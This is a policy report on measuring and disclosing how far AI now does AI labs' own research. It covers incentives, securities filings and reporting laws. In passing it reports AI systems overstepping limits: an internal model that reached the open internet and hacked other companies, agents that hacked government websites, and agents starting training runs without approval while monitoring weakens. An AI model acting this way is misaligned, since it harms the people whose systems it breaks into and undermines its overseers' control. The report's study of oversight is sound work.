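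The share of tasks that AI leads and the capital share have risen only slightly. But compute for AI's own experiments has almost doubled, people spend less time choosing experiments, agents can now start small training runs without approval, and monitoring has become less effective. The internal model's larger lead might only mean that the lab finished it shortly before the quarter ended. Together with the other changes, though, it would give outsiders good reason to ask for a full assessment before the next report.

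## Why is disclosure hard to get, and what does the law require?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI company to report how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose which figures to publish, and each had reasons to withhold others.

### Reasons to stay quiet

The records that show how much AI contributes also show how a lab works. Anthropic drew part of its automation index from Slack, where its staff discuss their work. In October, thezvi reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses in other firms' software. A spy with the same access could have learned a great deal about the lab, whereas a single percentage would reveal little. The risk of spying is therefore a better reason to limit who sees the records than to withhold the result.

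A lab's disclosures can also help its rivals, even if nothing is stolen. IFP points out that outsiders still have a poor understanding of how models improve as labs scale up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If a lab reported that this method had produced half of its latest gain and new data only a tenth, competitors would know where to direct their computing power without running the experiments themselves. Labs used to publish more of this information. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

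AI labs' legal exposure grew in 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry over the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials. It could then compare what each company told the public with what its staff knew. If a lab published a defect rate of 1% for AI-written code while an internal memo put the rate at 3%, the published figure could become evidence against it. A lab that published nothing would have no such statement to defend.

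Measurement is cheap by a frontier lab's standards. If two people each spent half an hour rating every task in a sample of 500, the work would take 500 hours. But those hours would come from researchers who already have little time to spare, and a deeper study takes much longer. METR's staff examined Anthropic's data for 11 weeks. Labs may also leave things out without knowing it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always notice promptly when its development sped up, and that it might miss this again.

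A high figure could also bring regulation closer. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would require reports on internal models shown to be able to materially speed up or automate AI research. A company that said AI had doubled its pace would be providing evidence that it had such a model. The announcement would also reach a worried public. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast.

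### Reasons to publish, and to exaggerate

Investors reward signs of rapid progress. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its valuation was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). That price assumes years of fast growth, and evidence that Claude speeds up Anthropic's own research supports that assumption. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's filing for the share sale to mean that "closing the loop", or RSI, is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepts the plan would welcome a rise in the automation index.

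Openness can also help with recruitment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, had joined earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. Publishing uncomfortable data helps a company keep such a reputation. A high figure could also attract recruits who want to work wherever research is moving fastest.

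Publishing a measure can also bring political influence. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic said it published its index because the public needed more information while the world considered slowing AI development. The first company to publish a measure has a good chance of setting the standard. If lawmakers adopted Anthropic's index, its competitors would have to fit their records to categories Anthropic drew up from its own work.

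These incentives should lead labs to publish impressive figures for AI's share of their output and withhold information about what causes their progress. Anthropic has largely done so. It announced in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code, and in November it removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report. OpenAI's success rates are an exception, since they show its agents failing most of the longer tasks.

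### The marketing objection

Critics say that talk of RSI is itself a way to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for its share offering, and it published its essay *When AI builds itself* three days later. Fortune (2026) remarked that a company valued at almost $1 trillion was preparing to go public while urging the industry to pause. Anthropic had actually written that the world should have the option to slow or pause.

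Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all getting on the RSI "hype train". The magazine asked Anthropic about the criticism that the company had overstated what its systems can do, but Anthropic did not respond.

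The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic had already dropped a related commitment in February 2026. It had promised in 2023 to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan said such one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog's author does not claim that Anthropic's rising value caused the change. The current policy still provides for delay in narrower circumstances.

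There are good replies to the charge. Anthropic warned in the June essay that its code figures overstated the gain in productivity, which would be odd in a sales pitch. METR later found from internal data that Anthropic's progress had sped up. thezvi finds that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly in its filing and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal business. If warnings of catastrophe sold shares, Anthropic should have given them more prominence there.

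METR's finding is strong evidence that the acceleration was real, but it does not show that Anthropic's timing was innocent. Nor does it support the looser claims of executives at other companies, which no outsider has checked.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if this document contains a materially false statement or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI argues that discussing existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic for five years and helped it stand out, but that the same words carry legal liability in a prospectus.

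Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October, and nearly a third of its 335 pages cover risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic warned that through recursive self-improvement its models could pass flaws on to later ones, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. The FTC demanded the same day that Anthropic's executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

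An amended version followed a week later. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) says Anthropic now warned that future models might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold of dramatically accelerated progress. The company had not designated any current model as meeting the threshold and was still assessing the data. It also did not expect that Claude could safely design and build successive models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control. Hunt notes that the company gave neither the evidence behind the warning nor a date for the changes.

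The company admitted to investors that it had been slow to notice past accelerations. This is consistent with METR's criticism of the August risk report, which came out three days after the amendment.

Liability makes an outright falsehood less likely, but a risk factor is still a poor guide to how probable a risk is. Investors rarely sue a company for warning of something that never happens, and the warning protects the company if it does happen. Lawyers therefore add warnings freely, and "may imminently" commits Anthropic to very little. Its statement about current models is more informative, because internal data could show it to be misleading. But "not designated" describes what Anthropic has decided so far, and that decision may lag behind the pace of its research.

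### The law in December 2026

The table covers two state laws, the EU's code of practice and three federal bills that IFP reviewed in August.

| Measure | Status | Models used only inside a lab | Does it ask for a figure on automated research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company publishes a safety framework that covers internal use and sends the state summaries of its risk assessments. | No |
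| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 | The company publishes a safety framework that covers internal use. | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The company assesses risks during development but reports on a model when it reaches the EU market. | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | The company explains how it reviews risks before internal use, reports on them confidentially and reports critical incidents within 72 hours. | No |
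| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, introduced June 2026 | The company reports on certain internal models that can speed up or automate AI research. | No, but the ability itself triggers a report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, introduced May 2025 | Staff who report dangers or violations get stronger protection. | No |

SB 53 is the most developed of the laws. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their published frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. By default, they also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months. A lab could describe its automated research in this summary, but it is not required to say how much it does.

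New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. IFP finds that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, which could include speaking up about automated research if an employee reasonably believed that it created a catastrophic danger or broke the law.

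The EU's code, which gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the automation of AI research among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks. But a company doesn't have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model until it places the model on the European market. A lab that used its best model only to build the next one might never have to write that report, or might write it months after the model had done its most important work.

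The federal bills address the subject more directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, though the public would not see them. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only measure in the table that makes the automation of research a reason to report, but it covers only models that show this ability "when unprompted". This leaves a large gap, because even an agent that leads a task usually works from a person's request. A company could argue that an agent working from a request is not acting unprompted, however much of the research it does.

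### Who wants new rules

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter depends on three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow that automation is a good response. IFP notes that the letter does not justify these claims in detail. According to IFP, the first has empirical support but remains uncertain, and the other two depend more on qualitative arguments.

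The letter shows why employees' opinions are a poor substitute for data. Its signatories may have seen things inside the labs that outsiders could not. According to IFP, Epoch AI's public benchmarking still showed no recent speed-up in August, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled came only in November. A reader in July had no way to tell whether the signatories had early evidence or shared a mistaken belief.

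In a September paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's co-founders urged policymakers to examine RSI. That month, Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a much wider public, and Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports. Within the industry, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

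Trump's opposition makes a federal reporting law unlikely for now, since Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a veto. The FTC doesn't need a new law because it is using powers it already has. Those powers cover unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The agency can therefore ask whether a company's published claims were true, but it has no general mandate to make labs measure their research.

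On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. His government plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact is only a proposal so far. It could cover risks from automated research, but Burnham has not said that it would require figures on automation.

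### The case against compulsory reporting

Opponents of mandatory reporting worry first about leaks. A reader of Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 article in favour of transparency, objected that it is hard to get scrutiny and early warning without passing sensitive information to other labs or hostile states, and asked whether mandates might lead labs to develop models in secret. Confidential reports to a government would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents have hacked government websites, so a government store of several labs' research secrets would need better protection than those sites had.

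A second worry is that the figures would be uninformative. No accepted method exists for measuring AI's share of research, so a company that had to report a number would choose the definition its lawyers preferred and keep using it. Compulsory disclosure can end up telling readers little, as with the long lists of warnings in share prospectuses. A law passed today might also lock in the wrong measure for years, while labs and outside researchers are still finding out which measures work.

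Compulsory reporting could also penalise careful companies. Suppose one lab reviews 10,000 of its agents' transcripts and finds 40 serious incidents, while another reviews 1,000 and finds 4. The rate is the same, but the press would report that the first lab had ten times as many incidents. A third lab that reviewed nothing would report no incidents. IFP says any policy must not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and it warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse.

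Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that transparency rules are a light form of intervention because they require companies to provide information without telling them what to do. He also said that AI companies assess their own work. The objections are convincing against a law that would make labs publish a single percentage for AI's share of their progress. They are weaker against confidential reports of facts that a lab's systems already record, such as how much compute its agents control. Such reports require no judgement about how much credit AI deserves, and they could go to a few officials. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt small firms from reporting.

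### Why voluntary reporting may stop at two companies

Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. Google promised the Biden administration that it would publish reports on all significant new models, yet in 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any information about its safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model, according to Transformer. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice.

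Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually good reasons to publish. Both have leading models, so reporting a high degree of automation makes them look strong, and each has an audience that compares it with the other. When OpenAI released its pretraining data, Anthropic followed within days. A company with weaker models has less reason to publish. A low figure would suggest to investors that it had fallen behind, and a high one would invite questions about why so much automation had produced a weaker model. It can also study what the leaders publish without publishing anything itself.

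The leading labs may also be unwilling to continue alone. According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but considers its other plans for pacing AI development useful only if the whole industry joins. The company also now has shareholders to satisfy, and it has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

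Securities law could still make some disclosure routine. A listed US company has to update the risk factors in its quarterly and annual reports when they change materially, so Anthropic may have to tell investors if its position on the RSI threshold changes. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI may go public in 2027, which would give it the same duty. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a loss of human oversight that did not threaten the share price could go unreported.
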